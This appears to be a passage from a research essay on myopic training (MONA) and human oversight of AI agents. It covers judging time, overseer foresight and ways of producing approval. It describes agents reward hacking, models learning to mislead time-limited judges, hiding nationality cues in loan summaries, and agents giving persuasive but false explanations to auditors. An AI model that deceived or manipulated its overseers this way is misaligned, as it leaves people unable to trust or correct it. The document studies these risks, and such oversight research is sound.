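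Checking the labels took much longer than making them. Four rounds of verification, at 20 minutes each, brought the total to almost two hours per record. Reviewers changed few labels, which Deshpande and colleagues take as a sign of high agreement, but a reviewer who sees an existing label may keep it where an independent judge would have chosen another. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) later found that these annotators had marked related errors in inconsistent places and that some of their written reasons contradicted the text they had marked. The two hours also did not include checking facts outside the record. An overseer working this way on the iron supplement review could notice that the agent contradicted itself, but not that it had misreported a trial.

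In Zhang and colleagues' study, three experts checked outside sources when they judged agents' failed attempts. If an agent had failed to find something on a website, the experts visited the site to see whether the information was there. They then had to identify the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This required working out how later actions depended on earlier ones, the kind of checking that $d$ stands for. The experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on the 184 attempts, an average of about 27 minutes of expert time per attempt.

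That figure would probably be higher for a fair sample of long records. Most of the attempts came from automatically designed teams and had at most ten turns. The longer ones came from a hand-built system, and the researchers left out most of that system's attempts at one set of questions because the long logs were so complex to annotate. The average therefore excludes many of the records that were hardest to judge.

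People can agree fairly well on where an agent went wrong if they have enough help. In *CodeTracer* (2026), annotators looking for the critical error in records of coding agents had the correct solution for comparison and could run the code when in doubt. On the 15% of records that two people labelled independently, Cohen's kappa was 0.73, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Someone overseeing training would often have no correct solution for comparison.

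All these annotators also did more than give a score. Someone who only has to choose a number between 0 and 1 doesn't need to write an explanation or identify the exact action that caused a failure. The times are therefore a rough guide to how long careful reading takes, and are less useful for estimating how long one training judgement would take.

### Judging finished work

The professionals in *GDPval* took an average of 109 minutes to assess work that takes 404 minutes to do, or about 27% as long. At median wages, the review cost $86 and the work $361. The tasks ranged from half an hour to 100 hours, and the share of time needed for review may have been very different at the two ends. The average therefore doesn't show that an overseer needs about eight minutes for each half-hour step. The 404 minutes is also how long a professional needs to do the work, not how much there is to read,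 since a week of analysis may end in a two-page memo.

The 109 minutes covers only the first time an expert graded a particular task. Patwardhan and colleagues note that review gets faster as a professional becomes more familiar with a task, which again suggests that a substantial part of the time is fixed. Experts still disagreed a good deal, even with nearly two hours of grading. When other experts reviewed cases where OpenAI's GPT-5 had lost to a human, they preferred GPT-5's work in about 23% of their ratings. Some of this disagreement is a matter of taste, since the graders also considered style and layout, so more time wouldn't necessarily reduce it.

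Grading a reproduced machine-learning paper took far longer. Starace and colleagues kept splitting each paper into smaller requirements until they estimated that an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. A requirement might be that the code for a certain experiment exists, or that it has run. The 20 papers produced 8,316 requirements, or about 416 per paper. If grading one attempt took 30 hours, each requirement would take a little over four minutes on average. The 15-minute limit excludes the fixed time an expert needs to become familiar with the paper.

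Judging time in *PaperBench* is large even compared with the time spent on the work. *PaperBench* recruited people with doctoral training in machine learning to attempt some of the papers, and compared their results with those of AI agents after 48 hours of effort. Thirty hours of grading would be more than 60% of that time, compared with 27% in *GDPval*. A higher share would be expected if judging time grew faster than the length of the work. But the *GDPval* experts ranked whole pieces of work and explained their choices, while the *PaperBench* graders checked hundreds of separate points, so the difference in the grading task could explain the higher share just as well.

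*PaperBench* also shows how designers can shift the work of checking connections from graders to the people who write the requirements. An attempt that meets every small requirement under a heading automatically meets the heading, so graders never have to judge how the pieces fit together. The writers have to consider that in advance, and they needed several weeks to write the requirements for each paper, with help from one of its original authors. The list can be reused for every later attempt at the same paper, but not for a different paper.

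Even with such a detailed list, Starace and colleagues considered it infeasible to establish that code is correct without running it, so they also checked whether it ran and produced the right results. A result can reveal a conflict between two distant lines of code that a reader would miss. Under MONA, an overseer can use only results that arrive within the step, since approval must not wait for later ones.

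### When judges run out of time

When judges have less time than they need, they make more mistakes. An early demonstration is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), in which people had a few minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. The researchers compared how well people judged two small language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots on people's judgements.

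In one task, 35 people recruited online had three minutes to judge the model's answer to a question about a long passage. The model chose between two possible answers and argued for its choice. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a short program, which they could run on their own test cases.

| Task | Source of the training reward | Time limit | Judges' error rate before training | After training |
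|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | General chat preferences | 3 minutes | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions about a passage | Judgements of similar answers | 3 minutes | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs | Two simple tests | 10 minutes | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Training barely made the models more accurate, but people approved their answers more often afterwards. On the passages, the judges did only slightly better than chance before the training and, in one case, worse than chance after it. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. Three minutes was too short to read one, let alone check the argument against it.

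The judges had the same time limit before and after training, so the limit doesn't explain why they got worse. The models had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence for wrong answers, and to write programs that were harder to read but still passed simple tests. In terms of the formula, training increased the time needed to judge an answer to a given accuracy without making the answer longer. So designers who measure judging times on an untrained agent may underestimate how long judging will take later in training. Each of these tricks fits inside a single response, so MONA would not prevent them if that response were one step.

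Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit, so their results can't show how many extra minutes would have restored the judges' accuracy. The models were also very weak by current standards. But in later studies with more capable agents, people still missed mistakes, even in small everyday tasks.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology company use an agent that browses the web. Each person supervised three tasks at once during a one-hour session. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or had technical problems, the person and agent together got a pizza order wrong in one of nine attempts, a list of tuna recipes wrong in five of ten, and a calculation about aquarium tickets wrong in ten of twelve. The aquarium question required combining the ages of two children, two kinds of ticket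 and four visits, so one mistake could make an otherwise sensible answer wrong. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, although the basket in the browser contained only two.

The same team then designed a clearer display and tested it on 12 people. They found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, while their overall accuracy hardly changed. But when they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer than people using the old display, by 0.85 standard deviations. With so few participants, the sizes of these effects are very uncertain.

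Layout can change judging times a good deal even when the record stays the same. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about what an agent had done, using either a new display or an existing one. With the new display, they were 74 seconds faster at questions about the files the agent produced and 59 seconds faster at questions about how it spent its time. These questions only required looking something up, so the study doesn't show that people judged the quality of the work faster.

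More time helps only if overseers use it for the right checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would show whether something was wrong. Designers therefore can't get the right amount of judging time by letting overseers stop when they feel sure.

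### Does it matter if the environment responds?

An agent can spend half an hour on one uninterrupted piece of writing, or on a series of searches in which each set of results affects what it does next. In a footnote, Farquhar and colleagues hypothesize that the searches are harder to judge, even if both records are equally long, because each response from the environment creates a point at which the agent could have gone a different way.

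To judge a series of searches, an overseer has to track what the agent knew at each point and whether it reacted sensibly. Judging how the agent would behave in general also requires considering the other responses it could have given. With two possible responses at each of ten points, there are 1,024 paths. The agent may also drift into situations that people don't understand, and Lindner told Filan that overseers might then trust the numerical reward more and their own understanding less.

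The argument about paths is strongest when an overseer judges a plan in advance. Once a step is over, only one path has happened, and the overseer can read it from start to finish. Responses can make judging easier. An error message shows that a command failed, and a screenshot shows that the agent opened the wrong page, which might be hard to work out from the agent's clicks alone. According to the same footnote, single steps are very hard to judge if they are very long or have very large effects. Removing the responses therefore wouldn't make a long step easy to judge.

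The human studies provide little evidence of how responses from websites and programs affect judging time. The annotators in *TRAIL* read records full of these responses, while the judges in *GDPval* saw only finished work. But the studies also differ in subject, length, type of judge and level of detail, and any of these differences could hide the effect of the responses.

Zhang and colleagues come closer with an experiment in which language models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4o, tried to find the decisive mistake in logs from one hand-built team of agents. The shortest group of logs had 5 to 17 turns and the longest had 93 to 130. The models did worse as the logs got longer, and almost never found the right turn in the longest ones. Longer logs have more turns to choose from, which explains part of this decline. A random guess is right about one time in ten in a log of ten turns, but less than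 one time in a hundred in a log of 120. The longer logs may also have come from harder questions, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

A model that judged the log one turn at a time was usually better at finding the exact mistake than one that saw the whole log at once, but it was worse at naming the agent responsible. On the hand-built system's logs, the turn-by-turn model also used about 88,000 tokens per log instead of 17,000, presumably because it had to reread the earlier turns each time. A human overseer who judges many short steps could have similar extra work if they need to remind themselves of the history before each one.

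None of these studies changed the length of the work while keeping everything else the same. Christiano and colleagues came closest by trying clips of different lengths on the same kinds of task, but they used very short clips and didn't publish the judging times. A better test would cut records of long agent tasks with known mistakes into pieces of different lengths, assign the pieces to judges at random, and measure how long the judges needed to reach, say, 90% accuracy. Testing the hypothesis about responses would also require pairs of records of equal length and difficulty, one with many responses from the environment and one with none.

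## Predicting the consequences of a short step

A one-minute step takes little time to read but can still be hard to judge, because its value often depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose the agent reviewing iron supplements emails a trial's investigators to ask for unpublished data. The overseer can read the email in seconds, but whether it was worth sending depends on whether the investigators reply, what they send, and whether their data change the report.

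In 2020, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo illustrated this problem with the example of an agent that sends an email. In ordinary RL, an overseer who can't tell whether the email is any good can give it a reward of 0 and wait. If a helpful reply arrives, the overseer rewards the agent then, and the algorithm credits part of that reward to the email. In myopic training, the algorithm credits no later reward to the email, so the overseer has to do the credit assignment by deciding immediately what the email is worth.

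Predicting the consequences of a short step can be hard. Suppose, for example, that a short email gets the data 40% of the time and a long one 25% of the time, and that the data would raise the report's final score by 0.2. The short email is then worth 0.08 and the long one 0.05. An algorithm could tell them apart fairly reliably by trying each about 150 times and counting the replies, without any theory of why researchers answer emails. The overseer has to detect the 0.03 difference just by reading the two emails.

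Christiano points out that small differences easily get lost when people estimate each value separately. If someone estimated Alice's happiness in a year with a cup of coffee, then without it, and subtracted to find the coffee's effect, they would get mostly noise. He suggests asking instead which of two actions is better, and by how much. An overseer may have no idea how much either email will improve the report, but still be fairly sure that busy people prefer short ones.

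Christiano sees no alternative to human foresight for judging very long-term effects. An agent working for human happiness might need to support basic science that improves cancer treatment decades later, but its overseer can't wait forty years to reward it. The reward can therefore reflect long-term effects only through the overseer's predictions, so the overseer's competence limits the agent's. Ngo accepts that plans lasting years or decades require some of this foresight. They disagree about consequences that show up within minutes, days or months, like the reply to an email.

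### The exchange between Ngo and Shah

Ngo thought ignoring these consequences was a large sacrifice. To approve good steps in advance, a supervisor has to understand every mechanism that makes them good, and may need to be much more intelligent than the agent. In ordinary RL, the supervisor only has to recognise a good result. It is easier to judge a speech after hearing how the audience reacts, or a startup idea after somebody has tried it. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could learn from a simple rule about who won. Ngo estimated that its development would have taken years or decades longer if people had first needed to understand the advantages of each move.

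Ngo also doubted that the sacrifice would buy any safety. For any approval function $M$, which scores an action $a$ in a situation $s$, there is an ordinary reward that makes the same behaviour optimal:

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

Here $s'$ is the situation after the action, and the last term is the highest approval available there. The formula subtracts in advance whatever the agent can earn at the next step, so setting up an easy next step brings no profit. Applied to the earlier checklist example, with $\gamma$ at 1 and assuming that the scores at five are the best the agent can get, it gives:

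| Checklist | Approval at ten | Score available at five | Converted reward at ten | Total for both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Easy | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.6 |

Ordinary RL favoured the easy checklist by 1.6 to 1.3 with the original scores, but with the converted rewards it favoured the demanding one, as myopic training does. Ngo concluded that myopic training makes no inherent difference to whether an agent learns to make long-term plans. Under either method, an agent does well if it can work out which actions lead to good results later.

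The MONA experiments don't refute this, because their ordinary RL agents received unconverted scores. Converting the feedback would also be difficult in practice, since someone would have to know the best score available after every possible action.

Replying to Ngo, Rohin Shah agreed that giving approval is a significant handicap, that the conversion works, and that myopic training need not produce an agent that thinks only about the short term. But Shah saw no reason to convert approval into rewards, because approval already indicates which steps deserve credit, and after the conversion the algorithm would have to work this out again. Ngo accepted that the conversion alone would make training worse, but said the benefit would come from overseers who later noticed that they had misjudged a step and added rewards to correct the mistake.

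On the effort that prediction takes, Shah answered that someone has to predict, because nobody can wait a hundred years before giving feedback on a single action. If people leave the predicting to the agent, they have to trust it to choose actions for reasons they would endorse, and Shah knew of no good way to ensure this. Shah therefore concluded that people have to make the predictions, perhaps with the agent's help.

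Shah mainly argued that mistakes in approval are less dangerous than mistakes in rewards. A small mistake in a reward can make catastrophic behaviour optimal, because gaining power and resources helps with almost any simple goal. In a well-known example of a badly chosen reward, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to go round in circles instead of finishing the race. A person judging its moves would not have approved. Shah admitted that a person giving rewards by hand would probably have prevented this too, but thought people are generally better at giving approval than rewards.

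Ngo objected that an overseer who approves whatever they expect to bring in more berries will also approve of gaining power, which helps an agent collect berries. Shah replied that an overseer who saw the agent trying to take over the world would disapprove. Ngo answered that an overseer who could notice this could equally well penalise it with an ordinary reward. Alex Turner, another safety researcher, thought approval might still be safer because a dangerous plan would need many separate judgements to combine. Ngo thought these judgements were not really separate, since each depends on the same prediction about what will lead to the goal.

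Shah and Ngo also discussed whether an overseer could score each action after seeing the agent's whole trajectory. Shah at first thought this could reduce the handicap. Ngo replied that it would bring manipulation back. If the agent's first ten actions trick the supervisor into thinking that the eleventh situation is wonderful, a supervisor who has seen that situation will approve all ten. Shah agreed that anyone worried about manipulation over a certain number of actions should judge before the agent has taken that many. MONA's stricter rule against using any later results protects against the manipulation Ngo described, but the overseer must then predict each action's consequences without seeing any of them.

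Ngo argued that even strict myopia might not prevent manipulation. Suppose an agent writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time, and the finished book will contain propaganda for AI. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to imagine the rest of the book, and may be persuaded by the propaganda they imagine. If they can't imagine the later paragraphs in enough detail to be persuaded, Ngo doubted that they could judge other detailed plans either. For example, a supervisor training an agent to build a rocket would have to know months in advance which nuts and bolts it needs. Evan Hubinger, also a safety researcher, objected that the argument fails if training scores an agent on how closely it matches what the supervisor would have done, because the supervisor then never has to predict the consequences of the agent's actions. Ngo granted this but did not expect such training to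 be competitive.

By the end, Shah and Ngo mainly disagreed about whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thought they usually do, since people mostly act on habits and rules of thumb, and most would refuse without any calculation to kill one person for organs that could save five. Ngo thought this works for familiar tasks but not for agents that find new strategies, because nobody knows in advance what the actions in a new strategy are worth.

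Shah and Ngo were mainly considering overseers more intelligent than the agent. Shah hoped to produce such overseers through *iterated amplification* and *debate*, methods in which AI systems help a person judge other AI systems, and Ngo agreed that much depended on how well amplification works. Shah also expected that an overseer less intelligent than the agent would probably have to focus on consequences.

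### What good foresight can achieve

In an appendix, Farquhar and colleagues prove two theorems about how well a MONA agent can perform. Both use a *value function*, $v_\pi(s)$, which is the total reward to expect from situation $s$ onwards if policy $\pi$ does the rest of the task. An overseer who knows the value function can set the approval for an action to the value of the situation it leads to:

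$$r^{A}(s_i,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[v_\pi(s_{i+1})\big]$$

The first theorem assumes that $\pi$ is the best possible policy. The MONA agent then picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and best achievable future reward. This is the Bellman condition for an optimal policy, so the agent behaves optimally over the whole task even though training optimizes only one step ahead.

In the second theorem, $\pi$ is an expert who may be far from perfect. Suppose that at 9:30 the expert would sort the papers by date, and the report would score 0.6 on average. If the papers were instead sorted by quality before the expert took over, the average would be 0.7, so the MONA agent learns to sort by quality. At ten o'clock it again picks whatever would work best if the expert took over from there, which can't be worse than what the expert would have done. Applying this argument at every step shows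 that, from any starting situation, the agent scores at least as well on average as the expert, while perfect imitation would only match the expert.

Real overseers don't know exact value functions, but the proof can be extended to cover mistakes. If each approval is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, the agent may choose an action up to $2\varepsilon$ worse than the expert's, because the overseer may overrate one action and underrate the other. Over $T$ steps, the agent could fall short of the expert by up to $2\varepsilon T$. With an error of 0.01 per judgement, this is 0.32 for a day of sixteen half-hour steps and 9.6 for a day of 480 one-minute steps. A report scored between 0 and 1 can't fall short by more than 1, so the second bound guarantees nothing. These are worst cases, and many real errors would cancel out. But two ways of spending a minute tend to differ less in value than two ways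 of spending half an hour, so overseers who shorten the step may have to judge each action more precisely.

In both theorems, performance is measured by the reward, including any flaws in it. In Camera Dropbox, an overseer with perfect foresight about the reward would approve of blocking the camera, and the MONA agent would learn the hack. So although the theorems show that myopic training need not make an agent incompetent, they don't show that it makes the agent safe.

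### How far ahead people look

People's ability to look ahead is easiest to measure in games. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board and try to get four in a row. They built a computer model that searches possible continuations and makes humanlike mistakes, such as sometimes overlooking patterns, and fitted it to each person's moves. The model fitted best when it searched four to six moves ahead, counting both players' moves.

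This depth increased with practice. The estimated depth for 30 players rose by about a quarter of a move per session over five sessions, and it also rose among 1,000 people who played on their phones. When van Opheusden and colleagues gave people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, those with more time looked further ahead but did not play better. According to the model, they also overlooked more patterns on the board, which cancelled the benefit. If something similar happens when people judge an agent's steps, spending extra minutes predicting the consequences may not improve their decisions about what to approve.

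The estimate of four to six moves may be too high. Players reported planning fewer moves, some earlier studies also found fewer, and the model gives lower estimates if it stops searching once its choice is unlikely to change. People also plan later moves only loosely. Comparisons with other tasks need care because, as *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* points out, planning depth has no single definition. That study defined it as the number of gems a person planned to collect on a route through a grid, and its puzzles needed depths from one to eight.

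These numbers also can't be converted into minutes of office work. An overseer who thinks "find the trials, discard the weak ones, combine the results" is looking only three moves ahead, but those moves cover most of a day. Looking ahead becomes difficult when each move has several possible replies and the best next move depends on which one arrives, because the number of possible futures then grows exponentially. According to *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, researchers believe that expert players of chess and Go search far fewer future positions than AI systems do.

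In unfamiliar situations, people seem to look less far ahead. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, tested over 1,000 people on 121 board games, almost all new to the participants. In one experiment, 238 people read the rules and estimated who would win before playing. A model that looked one move ahead and simulated about six complete games explained 81% of the variation in their estimates, compared with 65% for a model of an expert who looks about five moves ahead.

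People's estimates were still informative. For the 78 games in which Collins and colleagues could work out the result of perfect play, that result explained 62% of the variation in people's answers. So an overseer in a new situation may judge fairly well on average but misjudge the steps whose value depends on a long sequence of replies. The games also had simple, fully known rules, unlike most situations an AI agent might face.

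### Move 37

In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, AlphaGo surprised experts with move 37, which turned out to be very good. Farquhar and colleagues write that it would be difficult, if not impossible, to get such a move with MONA, because no human overseer could have predicted how much it would help.

Filan, who follows computer Go, thought this example was less damaging to MONA than it seems. Video of the match shows Lee returning to the board and thinking hard about the move. The commentators found it unusual, but seemed to begin to understand it once they had seen it. A good amateur would probably have rated the move poorly, but one of the best players of 2016 might have rated it highly. An overseer only has to recognise a brilliant move among those the agent tries, not come up with it.

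Some of the opening moves that Go programs discovered are harder to recognise as good. They look bad at first because a human player sees an obvious strong reply. The program then answers that reply in a way the human hadn't considered, and this may happen two more times before the human realises that the original move was good. Filan thought that looking about ten moves ahead would often be enough, in a game that typically lasts about 200. The players of the much simpler four-in-a-row game seemed to plan only four to six moves ahead. Experts could look further ahead by placing stones on a board and discussing the position, but each judgement would then take more human time.

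Lindner replied that a team of experts debating each move might train a player well beyond human level, though it would still miss some exceptional moves. Lindner had often recognised excellent research proposals from students that Lindner could not have come up with, and expected the same to hold for an agent's proposals. This supports Shah's side of the 2020 exchange, but only for proposals that an expert can recognise as good before anyone carries them out.

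Filan suggested testing this by training a Go program with MONA, using the value function of a strong amateur as the approval. By the second theorem, the trained program should play at least as well as the amateur, but nobody seems to have run the experiment to find out how much better it would get. Even a very good result would leave part of Ngo's objection unanswered, because a computer can evaluate millions of positions with an amateur's value function, while human overseers in most other fields would have to judge cases one at a time.

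### When partial foresight is worse than none

An overseer who looks further ahead can also approve a hack because they foresee a reward they would otherwise have missed. In the interview with Lindner, Filan described three possibilities. The overseer may not notice that a step will lead to a high reward later, so they have no reason to approve it. They may see both the high reward and the bad way in which the agent will get it, so they disapprove. The dangerous case is the third, in which the overseer correctly predicts the high reward but doesn't see what is wrong with the way the agent will get it.

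In the iron supplement review, an overseer who hasn't considered how the checklist affects the final score will find an easy checklist slightly inadequate. An overseer who fully understands the connection will see that the agent is making its own test easier. But an overseer who knows only that reports with this kind of checklist tend to score well may approve it. Lindner agreed with the general point but thought this case of partial understanding was less likely than the other two. He struggled to think of realistic cases in which someone predicts the future well without seeing the bad path.

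Filan gave the example of an agent setting up something that pursues a goal by itself, such as a computer program, a company, or a person with instructions. The overseer can check that the goal is right and that the program or company will probably achieve it, but can't work out how. Approving the step means approving whatever method the program or company uses. Forbidding agents to create such things would be hard to enforce because so many things qualify, and Filan thought even talking with a friend might count. Lindner accepted the example and had no general solution.

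In another of Filan's stories, an agent that makes chemicals accidentally produces one that leaves people slightly woozy and content. The overseer expects to be pleased with it later, so they approve it now, and the agent learns to make stronger versions. This resembles Ngo's novel, except that the agent never has to plan the manipulation. Lindner agreed that the story works, and said the risk depends on how often something that looks good now happens to set up a hack. An overseer may also be more suspicious when predicting their own future approval than they would be after taking the drug.

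### Six ways to produce approval

How much foresight an overseer needs, and how much protection remains, depends on where the approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues list six possibilities, roughly from safest to least safe. They don't compare the human effort each would require, so the middle column below is an estimate.

| Source of approval | Human effort | Multi-step hacking it lets back in |
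|---|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this step | Working out a complete plan for the rest of the task | Only hacks that would be part of the overseer's own plan |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | Judging why the step helps, without a complete plan | Hacks whose early steps look useful to the overseer |
| A research team or prediction market makes the prediction | Little for the overseer, possibly a great deal for the others | Hacks that the predictors foresee but the overseer doesn't understand |
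| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or in reality | Doing all the remaining work after every step | Hacks that the agent can nudge the overseer into completing |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Judging a simulated result for every step | Nearly all hacks that work in the simulator |
| The overseer waits for the real result and works backwards | Judging one result | Everything that ordinary RL allows |

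The first approach is very restrictive, because an overseer who can't finish the task can't approve good steps towards finishing it. Farquhar and colleagues expect that the second will often be the right choice, since people find it easier to evaluate a plan than to make one and carry it out. They used the second approach to build the approval in their main experiments. This approach still requires the overseer to predict what the agent will do next, and nobody seems to have measured how long people take to predict this for an AI agent.

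Prediction markets, in which people bet on what will happen, could draw on much more knowledge than any one overseer has. But traders make money by predicting the reward, whether or not the agent earns it honestly. In the loan experiment, a trader might notice that a summary hints at the applicant's nationality and bet on a high score. The overseer would see only the high price and approve the summary. Prediction markets could therefore produce, in practice, the dangerous partial foresight that Filan described.

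The last three approaches replace prediction with observation, but they require very different amounts of human time. Suppose a human works through the iron supplement review as fast as the agent. If the human finishes the task after every half-hour step, this takes 7.5 hours after the first step, 7 hours after the second, and so on, for a total of 60 hours for one eight-hour trajectory. With one-minute steps, the total is more than 1,900 hours. If the agent instead finishes the task in a simulator after every half-hour step, the overseer has sixteen reports to judge, which would take about 29 hours at 109 minutes each, the average in *GDPval*. Waiting for the real report requires only one such judgement, which takes less than two hours, but gives up all of MONA's protection.

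The approaches in the list that take more human effort are therefore not always safer. Finishing the task by hand probably takes the most human effort for long tasks, but it is less safe than simply predicting the consequences. Having the agent finish the task in a simulator takes less human effort and still offers some protection, because the agent can't learn hacks that rely on features of the world that the simulator lacks. But Farquhar and colleagues note that designers could just as well use ordinary RL in that simulator.

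### Letting a frozen model finish the task

Designers could avoid most of the human effort by having an AI model finish the task in the overseer's place. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan experiment. The agent wrote its summary of the application. A frozen model, which training did not change, then read it and accepted or rejected the loan. The score for that decision became the approval for the summary, so the agent still trained myopically.

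The agent can't coordinate with its own later decisions, because the frozen model makes the decision that counts towards the summary's approval, but it could still learn which summaries led the frozen model to the highest-scoring decisions. It soon learned to describe applicants of one nationality more favourably than the other, and the frozen model responded to the tone without any training to do so. When the researchers changed the nationality in an application, the decisions changed too, as under ordinary RL.

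The control-incentive theorem doesn't apply here, because the loan decision came after the summary and determined the summary's approval. The agent therefore had a reason to influence that decision. If a human finished the task in place of the frozen model, the agent could influence them in the same way. Shortening the optimisation horizon to one step doesn't help if the approval for that step depends on the result of the next one.

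Farquhar and colleagues expect hacking to increase as approval depends more on outcomes, but they leave it to others to test the whole range in a realistic setting. Heath began this with the short Camera Dropbox pilots, which calculated approval from two simple statistical models. One estimated the probability that a move belonged to the intended behaviour, the other estimated the probability that it belonged to the hack, and the approval was the difference between them. Even in the best run, the agent did the intended thing only 11.9% of the time, after training for 1,536 steps instead of about a million. An agent that rarely completes its task has few opportunities to hack, so the lack of hacking in these pilots is weak evidence of safety. Training the second model also requires someone to identify the hack beforehand, and MONA is meant for cases in which nobody can do that.

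## Making a short step understandable to its judge

Overseers have to understand a step before they can predict what it will lead to. Shortening the step usually helps, because there is less to read. But a very short step may not show enough of what the agent is doing for anyone to judge it.

### Steps that are too small to judge

Suppose the agent reviewing iron supplements scrolls down a page of search results. The overseer can see exactly what happened, but can't tell whether the agent is looking for every relevant trial or only for trials that favour iron, because it would scroll down in either case. The overseer could reasonably give 0.5 to the scroll and to almost anything else the agent might have done in those ten seconds, but the agent learns nothing if every option gets the same score.

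This is a good reason to follow Shah's advice, in the discussion of MONA, to put perhaps a hundred actions in each step if an action is only about ten tokens long. The iron supplement agent takes about 17 minutes to perform a hundred actions. Shah was answering a reader who had imagined AI models debating each ten-token action in about 10,000 tokens of text, a thousand times the length of the action. A debate of the same length about a hundred actions would be only ten times as long as the step.

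Grouping actions can help because the evidence from each one adds up. Suppose the overseer initially thinks it equally likely that the agent is searching carefully and that it is picking favourable trials. Suppose also that each action is 1.1 times as likely from a careful agent as from a biased one, and that the actions are independent evidence. After one action, the overseer can be only 52% sure that the agent is careful. After 24 actions, or four minutes of work, the odds are $1.1^{24}$, or nearly 10 to 1, so the overseer can be 91% sure. If each action is only 1.02 times as likely from a careful agent, reaching 90% takes 111 actions, or more than 18 minutes.

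These numbers are invented, and real actions differ greatly in how much an overseer can learn from them. An overseer can judge a 150-token email by itself, but probably not 150 tokens of scrolling and clicking. The lower limit on step length is therefore the shortest piece of work with a recognisable purpose, so no fixed number of tokens or minutes will suit every task. Overseers can judge shorter steps if they know what the agent was doing beforehand, but reading that history takes time.

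A step long enough for an overseer to understand may also be long enough for the agent to do serious harm. Farquhar and colleagues warn that safety may severely limit step length for strongly superhuman agents, and that nobody knows how severely. Even today, an agent can delete a folder with a single short command, while an overseer may need to see dozens of clicks to understand why an agent is running a search.

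Designers can ease this conflict by letting steps vary in length. In Karnofsky's version, a step ends whenever the agent proposes something it can't do in isolation, such as sending an email. The judge then has something meaningful to assess, and the agent has not yet affected the outside world. This works less well for an agent that has to click through live websites, since almost every action would need a proposal.

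### What the judge has to understand

Suppose that between 11:00 and 11:30 the agent deletes four of the twenty trials in its table. The overseer may want to understand what this step does, why the agent chose it, and what reasoning produced it. Each could take a very different amount of effort, as these invented figures show:

| What the overseer wants to understand | What they have to do | Time |
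|---|---|---|
| What the step does | Compare the table before and after | 1 minute |
| Why the agent chose it | Read the agent's stated reason, that the participants were anaemic, and check it in the four papers | 15 minutes and some medical knowledge |
| What reasoning produced it | Read 20,000 tokens of the agent's private notes | 1 hour |

An agent can give a sound reason for a step that wasn't its real reason. The notes might show that it deleted the trials because their results were awkward to summarise, and only afterwards noticed that the participants were anaemic. If the review is about people without anaemia, deleting the trials was still right, and an overseer who approves the step has judged its value correctly. But the overseer may be wrong about what the agent will do next, because an agent that deletes trials for their awkward results will eventually delete one that belongs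 in the review.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, similarly distinguish legibility from explainability. They call an output *legible* if a person can check whether it is correct, however the model arrived at it. *Explainability* means accounting for the model's reasoning, whether or not that reasoning is correct. A model can have either without the other, and they consider correctness more important when the stakes are high.

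Approval in MONA mainly requires legibility in this sense, since the overseer has to judge whether a step will help. This helps the budget, because reading the notes takes most of the time in the table. But legibility may achieve less than it seems to, since a model can hide information in text that reads normally, as in the loan summaries.

### Thinking that nobody reads

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes says he first assumed that the method must somehow limit how much unseen thinking an AI does. He learned through a long exchange with Karnofsky that only the proposed step has to look good to the auditor, however opaque the thinking behind it. Byrnes had found the name "process-based" misleading, since each proposal is the outcome of a process that nobody sees.

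Leaving the AI's thinking unread saves a great deal of human time, but the auditor's score still reinforces whatever private thinking leads to high-scoring proposals. Byrnes expects this thinking to include planning ahead, inventing new strategies and working out how the auditor will react. An AI that acquired harmful long-term goals could use the same abilities to pursue them. The concern depends partly on Byrnes's expectation that future AI will learn in a somewhat brain-like way, and Byrnes allows that the concern may not apply to systems built on language models.

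Designers could also limit hidden computation or use tools to inspect it. Byrnes thinks both might be good ideas, but neither is part of Karnofsky's proposal.

### When the agent explains itself

An agent can make a short step easier to judge by explaining it. The agent could say what it is trying to do, which would help when the step is too small to understand on its own. It could also tell the overseer where to look. If the agent gives the page on which each paper describes its participants, checking the four deleted trials might take four minutes instead of fifteen.

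Farquhar and colleagues allow the agent to explain its action before the overseer approves it, but concede that this can make single-step reward hacking more likely. Because the explanation is part of the step and shares its score, myopic training will reinforce a more persuasive explanation as readily as a better action. Suppose only three of the four trials had anaemic participants, but the agent claims that all four did. An overseer who trusts the explanation will approve the step, and myopic training will not correct the mistake later.

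Byrnes predicts that early in training the AI would simply explain why it was proposing each step, because auditors give higher scores to proposals they understand. The explanations would then become more elaborate, then subtly manipulative, and eventually include outright falsehoods wherever the auditors couldn't check. Byrnes still considers this much less bad than an AI manipulating people into helping it escape, and tends to agree with Karnofsky that learning to make proposals look better than they are is not the kind of habit that leads to a catastrophe.

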